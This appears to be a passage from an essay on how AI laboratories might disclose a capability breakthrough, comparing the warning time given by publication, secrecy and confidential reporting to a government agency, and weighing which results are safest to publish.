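Suppose publication halves Byrnes's longest lead time from 24 months to 12, everybody recognises the result within one month, and a prepared response takes six. The usable warning is five months. If the laboratory keeps the result secret until the capability arrives, outsiders get no warning and their response comes seven months late. If it tells a government agency in confidence, and the agency needs two months to check the claim, the lead time stays at 24 months and the usable warning is 16. On these assumptions, confidential reporting gives the most warning, as long as the agency can keep a secret and has the staff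 to judge the result.

Illinois has part of such a channel. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and critical safety incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But the channel covers harm, loss of control and similar events. Nobody has to report that a model has learned unusually well from little data, so a small laboratory with such a breakthrough would have to volunteer the information.

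A benchmark score is the safest thing to publish. Competitors learn from it that a better method exists, which may encourage them, but they learn little about how the method works. A laboratory could release its score, data and total compute at once and give the method only to testers. A cortical learning rule is harder to publish safely because describing the rule reveals the method, and neuroscientists normally publish such findings without thinking about AI.

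The experiments that measure search compute raise a milder version of the problem, because a search that finds an excellent learning rule produces the rule as well as the measurement. Researchers could publish the curve of data saved against search compute and withhold the rule until others had tested it. But if the curve showed that useful rules take little compute to find, other laboratories would still learn that such a search was worth trying.
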